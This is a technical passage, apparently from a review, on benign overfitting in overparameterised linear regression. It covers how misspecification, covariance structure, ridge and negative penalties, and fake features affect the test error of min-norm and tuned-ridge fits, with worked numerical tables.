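Xu and colleagues conclude that the larger model usually does better when there is little noise and may do worse when there is a lot. Their formulas put the exact boundary at σ² = 1. If σ² is below 1, so that the signal is stronger than the noise, the full model has a lower risk than every model with p < n. If σ² is 1 or more, no model beats predicting zero. With 256 data points, 1,024 frequencies and σ² = 0.5, the full model has a risk of 0.875, while the best model with p < n includes no frequencies and has a risk of 1.

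The frequencies are uncorrelated, so this gain comes from omitted features in random order, not from repeated measurements of hidden variables.

### Neural networks that stay close to linear

Hastie and colleagues explain why linear models might describe some neural networks. Training a very wide network can change each weight so little that the output is nearly linear in the changes. The network then behaves like a linear model in which each feature is the derivative of the output with respect to one weight at the random starting point. In this regime, called lazy training, gradient descent again leads to the min-norm fit.

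Montanari reviews what this implies for networks with one hidden layer. Once the number of weights p is well above the number of examples n, the linearised network has almost the same risk as an infinitely wide one, with a difference of at most order √(n/p), up to logarithmic factors. Adding more weights therefore has little effect on the risk, and most of the gain from overparameterisation comes soon after the threshold.

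The number of examples, n, then determines which functions the network can learn. With n well below d², the infinitely wide linearised network fits only linear functions of the input. With n between d² and d³, it can also fit quadratic functions, and so on. This holds for every method of this type whose kernel (the function that measures the similarity of two inputs) depends only on the inner product of the inputs.

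Montanari gives an example in which a large model does much worse than a tiny one. The target is the output of a single neuron, σ(w*ᵀx), with unknown weights w* and input dimension d. If the activation is smooth and increasing, gradient descent on one neuron gets close to the best possible error with somewhat more than d log d examples. A very wide network in the lazy regime fits the same training data exactly, but its test error stays large because it can learn only a polynomial approximation to the target, with a degree limited by the number of examples n. Its features stay as they were at the start of training, whereas the single neuron's feature adapts to the data.

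## What benign overfitting requires, and when misspecification breaks it

An exact fit to noisy training data can predict well, as in the latent space model, or badly, as the very wide network did when the target was a single neuron. Researchers call the good outcome "benign overfitting", but the word "benign" can stand for three different claims:

- Second descent: the test error falls again past the interpolation threshold.
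- Overparameterised optimum: the lowest test error on the whole curve lies past the threshold.
- Consistency: as the training set grows, the risk of an exact fit to noisy data tends to the lowest risk that any linear predictor with the same features can reach.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, describe consistency as the standard meaning of benign overfitting. Consistency concerns the excess risk, which is the risk of the fit minus the lowest achievable risk.

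The models with and without omitted features support these claims to different degrees:

| Setting | Second descent | Overparameterised optimum | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic features, whole signal included | Yes | No | No |
| Omitted share (1 + γ)^(−1.5), SNR of 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Omitted share (1 + γ)^(−3), SNR of 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Weak features in random order, SNR of 25 | Yes | Yes | No |
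| Latent space model with 20 hidden variables | Yes | Yes | Yes, if n and p/n both grow |

A second descent is the weakest claim, because the risk in all of these models is infinite at p = n if there is any noise or omitted signal, and so has to fall afterwards. An overparameterised optimum means that the model with the lowest test error has p > n, and *Fit without fear* (2021), a review of exact fitting, reports that this occurs in some linear models. The best model can still predict poorly. In the random-order example it has a test error of 0.67, of which only 0.04 comes from noise in the new answer.

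### Two effective ranks

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows which covariances make the min-norm fit consistent. It assumes that the mean of y given the features is a linear function xᵀβ, and that the features are linear combinations of independent, light-tailed random variables.

Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, from largest to smallest. For each k, Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks of the directions after the first k:

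r_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …) / s_{k+1}

R_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …)² / (s²_{k+1} + s²_{k+2} + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If the variance halves from each direction to the next, r_k is 2 and R_k is 3, even with infinitely many directions. The ranks are therefore large only if many directions have similar variances.

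The split index k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least Cn, where C is a constant greater than 1. It separates a few high-variance directions from a long, flat tail. If k* exceeds a certain fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ², and the fit is not consistent. Otherwise the variance is, up to constant factors,

σ² × (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The first term is the error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples, as in ordinary regression. The second comes from the noise that the fit stores in the tail. If the tail has many more than n directions of similar variance, the tail component of a new input is nearly at right angles to those of all the training inputs, so the stored noise hardly affects the prediction.

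The bias is at most a constant times the sum of squared coefficients, times s₁, times the larger of r₀/n and √(r₀/n) (plus a term that vanishes as n grows). Bartlett and colleagues therefore call a sequence of covariances benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero.

These conditions are in tension, because a small r₀/n means the total variance is not spread over too many directions, while a large R_{k*} requires a long tail. The latent space model meets both. With 20 hidden variables and a measurement SNR of 1, r₀ stays below 40 however many features there are, k* is 20 once n is large enough, and the tail has p − 20 directions of equal variance.

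### A benign covariance and one that is not

Suppose there are n examples, 10 features with variance 1, and n² more features with variance n^(−1.5), and all the features are normal and independent. The low-variance features have a total variance of √n, so r₀ is 10 + √n, which is small compared with n when n is large. The split index is 10 and R₁₀ is n², so the variance part of the test error is about σ²(10/n + 1/n).

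Suppose the ten strong features carry all the signal, with r² = 5 and σ² = 1. Montanari's formula for the shares that the fit recovers then gives these risks:

| Examples | Small features | Risk of the exact fit | Risk with the 10 strong features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0010 |

The exact fit is benign because its risk tends to zero. The small regression still has lower risk at both sizes, so consistency does not imply that overparameterisation minimises risk.

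Benign overfitting fails when the covariance has variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, because they shrink too fast to leave a flat tail for the noise. The variances after the k-th add up to about 1/k, and the next one is about 1/k², so r_k is about k. It reaches Cn only when k is about Cn, which is more than the number of examples. The excess risk therefore stays above a constant times σ², however large n is.

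Slower decay helps only within narrow limits. Bartlett and colleagues prove that feature variances of j^(−α) × ln(j + 1)^(−β) allow benign overfitting only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, the variance term of the test error falls roughly like 1/ln n, which is still about 0.07 at a million examples. They conclude that benign overfitting is unusual if the covariance is fixed and infinite-dimensional, and that it typically occurs when the tail is finite and its size grows faster than n.

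### Why isotropic features fail

If all p features have variance 1, both effective ranks after the first k directions are p − k. With p = γn, the term n/R_{k*} is at least 1/γ, which does not shrink as n grows. The lowest overparameterised risk in the baseline, 3.47 at an SNR of 5, also stays the same as n grows.

Letting p grow faster than n does not help, because r₀/n = p/n then goes to infinity and the risk rises back to the null risk. Dar and colleagues conclude that the min-norm fit to isotropic features is never consistent, however fast p grows. To be consistent, the fit needs a few high-variance directions that carry almost all the signal.

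### The min-norm fit as weighted least squares

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem assumes that y is, on average, linear in the features. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, drops that assumption and reaches a much less favourable conclusion. In his model, each flat has a fixed number of main features, x, which can have any distribution, and a very large number of filler features, v. The rent y can depend on the features in any way.

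The fillers of different flats are nearly at right angles. Bartlett and colleagues require something close to this, because n/R_k equals n times the average squared inner product of two flats' fillers, divided by the square of their average squared length. Shamir's proof needs more fillers than theirs, and in his standard case p must grow faster than n³.

The second step uses the exact fit. If b is the list of coefficients on the main features, they leave an error of eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀb on flat i, which the fillers must make up. When the fillers are at right angles, the cheapest way to do so adds eᵢ²/|vᵢ|² to the sum of squared coefficients, where |vᵢ|² is the squared length of the flat's filler list. The min-norm fit therefore chooses b to minimise

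|b|² + e₁²/|v₁|² + … + eₙ²/|vₙ|²

As n grows, the sum over flats becomes much larger than |b|², so b tends to the coefficients that minimise the weighted mean squared error E[(y − xᵀb)²/|v|²].

Finally, the fillers of a new flat are nearly at right angles to those of all the training flats, so they contribute almost nothing to its predicted rent, which tends to xᵀb.

The best linear predictor minimises the unweighted average E[(y − xᵀb)²]. If the average of y given all the features is xᵀβ, the weights make no difference, because β is the best choice at every x. Otherwise the weighted and unweighted minimisers generally differ. A flat with large fillers gets little weight, because the fit can absorb its error with small coefficients on the fillers, without changing b. Shamir concludes that we should not expect benign overfitting in regression beyond the well-specified case, which he considers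 the exception in practice.

### A noiseless example

Shamir's simplest example has one main feature x, uniform on an interval around zero, and y = eˣ with no noise. Each of the p − 1 fillers is a standard normal variable times √(y/(p − 1)), so the sum of their squares is close to y.

Let x run from −1 to 1. The main feature has variance 1/3, each filler has variance 1.18/(p − 1), and the features are uncorrelated. Then r₀ is about 4.5, k* is 1 and R₁ is p − 1, so the covariance is benign if p grows faster than n.

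The model has no intercept. The best coefficient on x is E[xy]/E[x²] = 0.368/0.333, or about 1.10. The min-norm fit weights each example by 1/y, and its coefficient tends to

E[xy/y] / E[x²/y] = E[x] / E[x²/y] = 0

The fit reproduces every training answer, all of which are positive, but its predictions for new inputs tend to zero. Its test error tends to 1.81, compared with 1.41 for the best linear predictor.

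Much of this error comes from the missing intercept. The same weighted formula gives the limits when the main features also include a constant and then x²:

| Main features | Best linear predictor | Limit of the min-norm fit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.41 | 1.81 | 29% |
| constant, x | 0.0263 | 0.0332 | 26% |
| constant, x, x² | 0.00072 | 0.00090 | 25% |

Adding two relevant features lowers the test error about 2,000-fold. In each row, though, the fit's test error ends up about a quarter higher than that of the best predictor using the same features, and no amount of extra data or fillers closes that gap.

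The failure occurs only if the target is not linear in x and the length of the fillers varies with x. If every example had fillers of the same length, the weights would cancel and the coefficient in the first row would tend to 1.10, even though eˣ is curved. The same would happen if the lengths varied independently of x and y. In general, the weights do no harm if they are uncorrelated with the product of each main feature and the error of the best linear predictor.

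Shamir's example also violates Bartlett and colleagues' assumption about the features, because the fillers are uncorrelated but not independent. They all share the factor √y. The covariance doesn't capture this dependence, so it isn't enough to determine whether overfitting is benign.

### Omitted features leave a correctly specified problem

Shamir's result is compatible with the finding that misspecification favours large models, because the two results concern different kinds of misspecification. Omitted features that are normally distributed and independent of the included ones act only as extra noise. The regression on the included features is then still correctly specified, so Bartlett and colleagues' theorem applies with a larger noise variance.

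Suppose an omitted normal feature contributes a signal of 1 in the benign example above. The noise variance in training is then effectively 2, and the risk is 1.25 with 100 examples and 1.003 with 10,000. The fit is consistent, since it approaches the best predictor that uses its features, but the risk tends to 1 because those features carry no information about the omitted one.

In Shamir's example, by contrast, the model contains x, which determines y completely, but the error of the best linear predictor depends on x. This error is positive at both ends of the interval and, with an intercept in the model, negative in the middle, so a weighting that depends on x changes the fit.

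Omitting a feature can also make the average of y nonlinear in the included features. For example, a linear model of rent might include the number of storeys in the building but omit whether it has a lift. If few buildings below five storeys have lifts, and most taller ones do, average rent rises steeply around five storeys, so the model's error depends on the number of storeys. If flats in tall buildings also have larger fillers, the min-norm fit gives those flats less weight and ends up away from the best linear predictor. Omitted features that are jointly normal with the included ones cannot cause this problem, because the average of y given the included features is then linear.

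The results also use different benchmarks. Hastie and colleagues and Belkin and colleagues compare a large model with smaller ones, whereas Shamir compares a model with the best predictor that uses the same features. The models in the table above improve on smaller ones but do not match the best predictor on their features.

### One fit for every loss function

Shamir gives a more general reason to expect such failures. A coefficient vector that fits the training data exactly has zero training error under every loss function, whether squared, absolute or weighted. The min-norm fit is therefore the same for every loss, but the best predictor on new data differs from one loss to another, so the fit cannot be consistent for all of them.

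Suppose y follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the only main feature is a constant, and the fillers of all examples have the same length. The min-norm fit tends to the mean, 1, which is the best prediction for squared error. The best prediction for absolute error is the median, about 0.69, which gives an expected absolute error of 0.69, compared with 0.74 at the mean. The fit is therefore benign for squared error but not for absolute error.

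Misspecification does less harm in classification, because only the sign of the prediction matters. Shamir shows that the max-margin classifier tends to minimise a squared hinge loss, which penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The loss is again weighted by 1/|v|², but this distortion often leaves the sign correct. He proves that, for almost any linearly separable distribution of the main features, overfitting is benign for at least some positive rate of wrong labels.

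### Normal features and later results

Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, show that a curved target does not by itself prevent benign overfitting. They assume normal features and let y be any function of an independent random term and k linear combinations of the features, so the noise may also depend on the features. Apart from a mild condition on the tails of y, they require that k/n tends to zero, that n/R tends to zero for the remaining directions, and that those directions have little total variance relative to n. The ratio of the min-norm fit's test error to that of the best linear predictor then tends to 1.

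This agrees with Shamir's formula. For normal features with a large effective rank, the squared length of the fillers is nearly the same for every example, so the weights cancel. In one simulation, the target was 1.5x₁ + |x₁|cos x₂ plus noise proportional to x₃. With many low-variance fillers, the test error stayed nearly flat as the ridge penalty shrank and the model approached an exact fit.

Whether real data resemble Shamir's example or normal features therefore depends largely on filler lengths. An analyst can check this by removing the few highest-variance directions from the inputs and testing whether the squared length of what remains varies with the main features. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, their theory seems to hold well beyond normal features, but their proof does not cover those cases. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) analyses a model in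 which the usual guarantee holds only for a weighted squared error, and warns against assuming that results for normal features carry over. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem does not cover wide neural networks in the lazy regime, whose features are not combinations of independent variables.

In 2025, *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* still described the min-norm fit in well-specified linear regression as the best-understood case. Barzilai and Shamir mostly keep the well-specified linear setting but use a different norm. They do so because optimisers such as Adam lead, in some settings, to the exact fit whose largest absolute coefficient is smallest, rather than the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

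Their main theorem assumes independent features without heavy tails, a signal that depends on only a few features, and N fillers with equal variance s². For the sum of squares, their condition is that s²N is much smaller than n and N is much larger than n, which matches the condition of Bartlett and colleagues. For the largest coefficient, s²N² must be much smaller than n. With n² fillers, each filler's variance must therefore be far below 1/n in the first case and far below 1/n³ in the second.

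The interpolating fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients behaves differently. Earlier work proved that this fit is benign for normal features with a suitable covariance. Barzilai and Shamir keep the covariance but replace the normal features with coin flips, each equal to plus or minus a fixed number, and use more than 2n × 2ⁿ features. For a suitable noise distribution, the risk is then at least σ² × ln(n)/9 with probability at least one fifth, and this lower bound grows with more data.

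With so many coin-flip features, every pattern of signs across the n examples is likely to appear as a feature. The norm needed to absorb the errors then depends only on the largest error, so the fit adjusts its main coefficient to reduce that error rather than the average squared error. A few extreme noise values can therefore determine the result. The target in this example is exactly linear, so even a well-specified model with a benign covariance can overfit harmfully if the analyst minimises a different norm.

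## Ridge penalties and irrelevant features: how much of the gain is regularisation

The exact fits compared so far use no penalty, which puts small models at a disadvantage. With 100 flats and 80 features, few analysts would use least squares without a ridge penalty, which removes most of the variance near the interpolation threshold. If a small model with a penalty predicts as well as a large one without, then the large model beats the unpenalised small one because the min-norm fit shrinks its coefficients, and its extra features contribute little.

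### The best penalty for isotropic features

With a penalty of λ, the ridge coefficients are (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy. We will call nλ the total penalty. Along a direction in which XᵀX has eigenvalue ℓ, the fit recovers a share ℓ/(ℓ + nλ) of the true coefficient, and the noise adds a variance of σ²ℓ/(ℓ + nλ)². If the features are isotropic, the squared true coefficient averages r²/p in every direction, so the expected risk is the sum over all p directions of

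((r²/p)(nλ)² + σ²ℓ) / (ℓ + nλ)²

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove this for normal features. Each term is lowest at nλ = pσ²/r², whatever the value of ℓ, so a single penalty is best for every direction at once. Dividing by n gives

λ* = σ²γ/r²

The best total penalty is thus the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient. It increases with more noise, or when the same signal is spread over more features.

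At this penalty, each term of the sum equals σ²/(ℓ + nλ*). The risk is therefore σ²γ times the average of 1/(s + λ*) over the Marchenko–Pastur eigenvalues s. Hastie and colleagues prove this limit without assuming normal features. Combined with the quadratic equation for that average, it makes the lowest ridge risk R the positive solution of

R² + (σ² + r²/γ − r²)R − σ²r² = 0

With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and a model that contains the whole signal, the two fits compare as follows:

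| γ | Min-norm risk | Ridge risk at λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.79 |
| 1.81 | 3.47 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

The peak disappears, and the penalty matters less and less as γ grows.

### Tuned ridge with omitted features

Omitted features enter through the substitutions used before. The included signal is r²κ, the effective noise variance is σ² + r²(1 − κ), and the best penalty becomes

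λ* = (σ² + r²(1 − κ))γ / (r²κ)

A model that omits more signal needs a stronger penalty. Its risk is the solution R, evaluated at the substituted values, plus the misspecification bias r²(1 − κ).

Under the polynomial decay rule, in which the omitted share is (1 + γ)^(−a), an SNR of 5 gives these results for the best model of any size:

| a | Best γ, min-norm | Risk | Best γ, tuned ridge | Risk |
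|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 4.91 | 2.0 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.62 | 1.4 | 4.16 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.33 | 1.1 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.09 | 0.96 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 3.66 | 0.78 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 1.65 |

At a = 1.5, where the overparameterised min-norm model had its largest advantage, a tuned penalty doubles the improvement over predicting zero, from 0.67 to 1.33. With that penalty, crossing the threshold barely changes the risk, which is 3.69 at γ = 0.9, 3.68 at γ = 1 and 3.67 at γ = 1.1. Using 350 features rather than 100 therefore helped mostly because the model had no penalty. Adding features up to the threshold still matters, since the model with only the ten strongest features has a risk of 4.64 even with its best penalty.

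Hastie and colleagues find that tuned ridge has a lower risk than the min-norm fit at every γ and every SNR, with or without omitted features. Part of this is true by definition, because the min-norm fit is ridge with a vanishing penalty. For a = 2, they observe that the risk of tuned ridge appears to be lowest near γ = 1, with the minimum moving closer to 1 as the SNR grows. They therefore suggest that an analyst who tunes the penalty should use about as many features as training examples, which is the worst choice without a penalty. The table supports this for slow and moderate decay, but at a = 5 the best ridge model has only 59 features per 100 examples.

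The advice fails when nobody can rank the features. In Belkin and colleagues' example with features in random order, there are 100 features, 40 training examples, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. The limiting ridge formula gives these test errors:

| Features | Min-norm | Tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 3.04 | 0.88 |
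| 80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The ridge penalty removes the peak in test error, but the error still falls as features are added. With 40 features or fewer, the test error of tuned ridge never gets below 0.92, and adding the remaining 60 features lowers it by more than a quarter. The full model hardly needs a penalty. The large model does better here because it omits less of the signal, even when the small models are penalised too.

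### More data and more features under a tuned penalty

The sum of terms σ²/(ℓ + nλ*) also shows why tuned ridge never gets worse with more data. The best total penalty, nλ* = pσ²/r², does not depend on n. Adding a training example adds a row to X, which can raise the eigenvalues of XᵀX but cannot lower them, so no term can grow. Nakkiran and colleagues use this argument to prove that the expected risk of optimally tuned ridge never rises with n, for any true coefficients and any finite n and p, if the features are isotropic and normal and the model is well specified.

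They prove a matching result for model size. Each model is fitted to a random projection of the inputs onto fewer dimensions, so every added dimension carries the same share of the signal on average, as when features are added in random order. Under this condition, the expected risk of tuned ridge never rises as dimensions are added. Under the polynomial rule, later features are weaker, so the condition fails and the risk of tuned ridge can rise again for large models.

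The same pattern appeared in experiments that did not meet these assumptions. Nakkiran and colleagues trained random-feature classifiers on 500 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. Test error peaked as the number of features grew when the penalty was small or absent, but not under the best penalty. For five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error under the best penalty fell almost steadily with network width. The best penalty depended on the width, so a researcher who fixes one penalty and varies the width may still see a peak.

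Tuning the ridge penalty does not guarantee that test error falls as training examples are added. One counterexample has two features, exactly one of which is active in each example. With probability 0.98 the first feature is active and y is 1. With probability 0.02 the second is active and y is +20 or −20 at random. The best predictor is linear, yet the test error of tuned ridge rises from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. A weak penalty suits the first feature and a strong penalty suits the second, which is noisy, so no single penalty is ideal for a training set that contains both.

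For correlated normal features, Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that more data never increases the risk of optimally tuned ridge regression, and they checked a sufficient condition numerically. Results in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) imply, in a certain sense, that this risk improves steadily with sample size.

### Finding the penalty from the data

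The formula for λ* contains r², κ and σ², which an analyst does not know. λ can instead be chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training answer from a fit to the other n − 1 examples and averages the squared errors. A shortcut gives these errors without the n extra fits. If A = XXᵀ + nλI, the error on example i is the i-th entry of A⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of A⁻¹. Hastie and colleagues show that this also works for the min-norm fit, where the training errors are all zero and the textbook version of the shortcut gives 0/0.

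They prove that, for independent features and on average over the direction of the true coefficients, the cross-validation error converges to the test error, uniformly over any range of positive penalties bounded away from zero. Choosing the penalty with the lowest cross-validation error therefore gives the same limiting risk as using λ*. On a large data set, cross-validation can reach the tuned-ridge values in the tables above.

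The method can still work when the model is misspecified. Omitted features that are independent of the included ones count as noise, which the theorem allows. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) covers a true function that is not linear in the included features. It studies generalised cross-validation, which estimates test error by dividing the training error by (1 − t/n)², where t measures how closely the fit can follow the training answers. The estimate converges to the test error uniformly over a range of penalties that includes zero and some negative values, provided that the nonlinear part of the target vanishes as the problem grows. In simulations with 100 examples and up to 4,000 features, ridge tuned this way predicted about as well as ridge with the best possible penalty and clearly better than the lasso, which penalises the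 sum of absolute coefficients.

Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, avoid searching over penalties. They write the condition for the best penalty as λ = σ²H(λ), where H depends on the singular values of X and on the true coefficients. They then insert estimates of the unknown quantities and iterate. The iteration converges if the noise is small enough. On synthetic data, the resulting error was near the optimum, and the method needed one extra ridge fit below the threshold and two above it.

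### Why weak columns act as a ridge penalty

For isotropic features, the best penalty is always positive. Hastie and colleagues find that the same holds for correlated features if the signal has no special relation to their covariance. But in the latent space model, where many features measure a few hidden variables with error, they find that the best positive penalty shrinks to zero for large γ, even if y contains noise. With a tuned penalty, the risk in this model falls throughout as features are added.

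The reason is that the measurement errors already supply a penalty. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, prove the same effect for columns of pure noise. Adding q columns of random numbers with mean zero and variance Λ/q to any table X changes XXᵀ much as the measurement errors did. The new columns add about Λ to each diagonal entry. To each off-diagonal entry they add a sum with mean zero and variance Λ²/q, which vanishes as q grows. In the limit, XXᵀ becomes XXᵀ + ΛI, the matrix that ridge regression with total penalty Λ uses. The coefficients on the original features therefore converge to the ridge coefficients. The predictions converge too, because the random entries of a new example are nearly at right angles to those of the training examples. In a simulation with 64 examples and 50 features, about 200 random columns came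 close to the limit.

The argument requires many random columns, each of them weak, but they need not be independent of the original features or of y. A single strong irrelevant column adds large off-diagonal entries and behaves like noise rather than a penalty.

In the latent space model, the limiting fit was a ridge regression on the d hidden variables with a total penalty of d/μ, where μ is the measurement SNR. If the hidden variables have a total signal of r² and y has noise variance σ², the best total penalty is dσ²/r², which is d divided by the SNR of y. The built-in penalty is therefore too strong whenever the SNR of y is greater than μ, and adding a further positive penalty then makes the predictions worse. Hastie and colleagues used μ = 1 and an SNR of 100 for y, so the best non-negative added penalty should be zero.

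### Real data with no need for a penalty

Kobak and colleagues first used a liver toxicity data set with the activity of 3,116 genes and ten blood measurements for 64 rats. They predicted each measurement from the genes by ridge regression and estimated the error by cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error for each of the ten measurements had a clear minimum at a positive penalty. With all 3,116 genes, the error for five measurements was lowest at the smallest penalty tried. For four others, the error came close to its minimum as the penalty approached zero.

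In their interpretation, a few high-variance combinations of genes predict the outcome, while thousands of low-variance ones act as a penalty. But going from 50 to 3,116 genes also leaves out less of the signal, in addition to adding this penalty. The flat curves show that the large model needs no further penalty, but they don't show how much of its accuracy comes from shrinkage.

A simulation isolates the effect using 64 examples and p normal features, each with variance 1.1 and a covariance of 0.1 with every other feature. All features have the same coefficient, and the SNR is 10 for every p. The whole signal therefore lies along one direction, the average of all features, which also has by far the largest variance. The best total penalty was positive with 50, 75 and 150 features, negative from about 600 features, and −150 at 1,000 features. When the features were uncorrelated, the best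 penalty was never negative and grew in proportion to p.

*On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) gives a precise theory of the effect for large n and p and reports that a vanishing or negative penalty can also help in certain two-layer neural networks.

### Negative penalties

When the penalty λ is negative and p > n, the penalised training error has no minimum. Adding a vector v with Xv = 0 can make the coefficient vector arbitrarily long, which lowers the penalty term without changing the fit. The formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y still defines a sensible estimate, provided that nλ stays above minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. This estimate minimises the penalised error among coefficient vectors that are weighted sums of the training inputs.

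If weak columns have already added Λ to the diagonal of XXᵀ, a total penalty of −Λ/2 removes half of it. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best remaining total penalty for isotropic relevant features with noise columns added. It is approximately pσ²/r², where p is the number of relevant features, minus the penalty that the noise columns supply, so it is negative when they supply more than about pσ²/r².

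For example, suppose the latent space model has 100 examples, 20 hidden variables, μ = 1, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.2 in y. As p grows without limit, the built-in penalty on the hidden variables is 20, while the best penalty is 4. In this limit the min-norm fit has a risk of 0.073, and a total ridge penalty of −0.8p would lower it to 0.047. With 2,000 features this penalty can't be used, because the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is only about 0.6p. That eigenvalue exceeds 0.8p only when p is many times n.

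The same limit appears in real data. Kobak and colleagues fitted 2,000 random wave-like features to 64 handwritten digits from MNIST, treating the digit as a number. In 80 of 100 random training sets, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ was above 100, and across these sets the best total penalty was about −80. In the other 20, test error rose sharply wherever the penalty came near minus the smallest eigenvalue. Anyone using a negative penalty therefore needs to check the eigenvalues of their training set.

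Research from 2025 and 2026 treats the negative penalty as a correction for too much shrinkage. Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, study small data sets and models with a fixed, limited set of features. In the population version of the problem, ridge multiplies the coefficient along a direction of variance s by s/(s + λ). For negative λ, this factor exceeds 1 and is largest in the directions of lowest variance. They prove that the best adjustment can be negative if a model already applies a positive penalty and much of the signal lies in low-variance directions.

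This looks like the opposite of the case studied by Kobak and colleagues, where the signal lies in high-variance directions. In both cases, an existing penalty is too strong for the directions that matter. In the work of Kim and Oh, the analyst has set that penalty, whereas in the overparameterised case the low-variance features supply it. Kim and Oh's method allows negative values only when all eigenvalues of the sample covariance are positive, which rules them out when there are more features than examples.

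A ridge penalty is a blunt correction because changing it changes the shrinkage in every direction. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) runs gradient descent with a negative penalty and stops after a finite number of steps. The paper analyses a covariance with a few strong directions, the head, and many weak ones, the tail. Let ρ be the ratio of tail to head variance levels. The risk from recovering the strong part is of order ρ for the stopped descent and at least of order √ρ for negative ridge, and it does not vanish for positive penalties. At ρ = 0.01, up to constant factors, the risk is 0.01 for the stopped descent and at least 0.1 for negative ridge. In such models the gain over the min-norm fit can be large, but it depends on the signal lying in the head.

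### Fake features

Random columns with a suitably small variance reproduce a ridge penalty. In practice, irrelevant features often vary as much as relevant ones, which makes their effect less favourable. *Estimation under Model Misspecification with Fake Features* (Hellkvist, Özçelikkale and Ahlén, 2022) analyses this case. The model includes k relevant features and p − k fake ones, which are independent of everything else, and it omits other relevant features. All features are independent normal variables with unit variance, and the fit is minimum-norm.

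They measure the estimation error, which is the expected squared distance between the true and fitted coefficients of the relevant features. The fit counts as setting the coefficients of omitted features to zero. Write S for the signal of the included features and U for that of the omitted ones. The estimation error is

U + (U + σ²) × k/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2

U + S(1 − n/p − f) + (U + σ²) × nk/(p(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2

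f = (p − k)n(p − n) / ((p − 1)p(p + 2))

Without fake features, p equals k and f is zero, so the formula reduces to the exact risk derived earlier. With fake features, the noise spreads over all p coefficients, and only a fraction k/p falls on the relevant ones. The term f is the signal that the fit wrongly assigns to the fake features, which counts towards prediction error but not estimation error.

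Below the threshold, each fake feature raises the error, since it shrinks n − p − 1. Fake features can therefore help only by pushing the model past the peak, and whether this pays depends on how close to the peak the model was. Suppose there are 100 examples, with S = 4.5, U = 0.5 and σ² = 1:

- With 90 relevant features and no fake ones, the estimation error is 15.5. Adding 120 fake features lowers it to its minimum of 2.81.
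- With 20 relevant features, the error is 0.88 without fake features. No number of fake features past the threshold brings it below about 1.54.

In the first case, tuned ridge on the 90 relevant features alone gives a test error of 2.28. Adding irrelevant features helps because it stabilises a badly conditioned fit, but a ridge penalty does this better.

Hellkvist and colleagues point out that the estimation error can be lowest in the overparameterised range even when the prediction error is about equal in the under- and overparameterised ranges, so a model may learn the relevant coefficients while predicting poorly. In the example with 120 fake features, the prediction risk is 4.23, compared with 2.81 for the coefficients.

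*Regularization Trade-offs with Fake Features* (2022), by the same authors, adds a ridge penalty and proves an upper bound on the prediction error that holds with high probability. Its simulations use 200 examples, with 100 relevant features included in the model and 100 omitted. The error was lowest with more than 1,000 fake features when the penalty was weak, but with the fewest fake features when the penalty was strong enough. The best penalty grew with the number of fake features, and so did the error at that penalty.

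In their setting, adding fake features lowers the error mainly by moving the fit towards predicting zero. The included signal, the omitted signal and the noise variance are each 100. Without a penalty, the exact formulas give a risk of 302 for the 100 relevant features alone and 226 after 1,000 fake features are added. That is still worse than predicting zero, which gives 200, and tuned ridge without fake features, which gives about 156.

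*Getting Better from Worse* (2020) notes that, whenever the best ridge penalty is not zero, adding suitably weak noise features improves on using the original data alone. A drop in test error after adding a feature therefore does not prove that the feature is related to the outcome, because the drop may come from shrinkage.

### Telling shrinkage from smaller misspecification

Fake features offer a way to separate the two sources of gain. Replacing weak relevant features with fake ones of equal variance keeps p, and with it the shrinkage, but adds no signal. A comparison for a = 1.5, an SNR of 5 and 100 flats uses the limiting formulas:

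| Features in the model | Risk without penalty | Risk with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 strongest | 4.93 | 4.64 |
| 100 strongest | infinite | 3.68 |
| 100 strongest and 250 fake | 5.18 | 4.54 |
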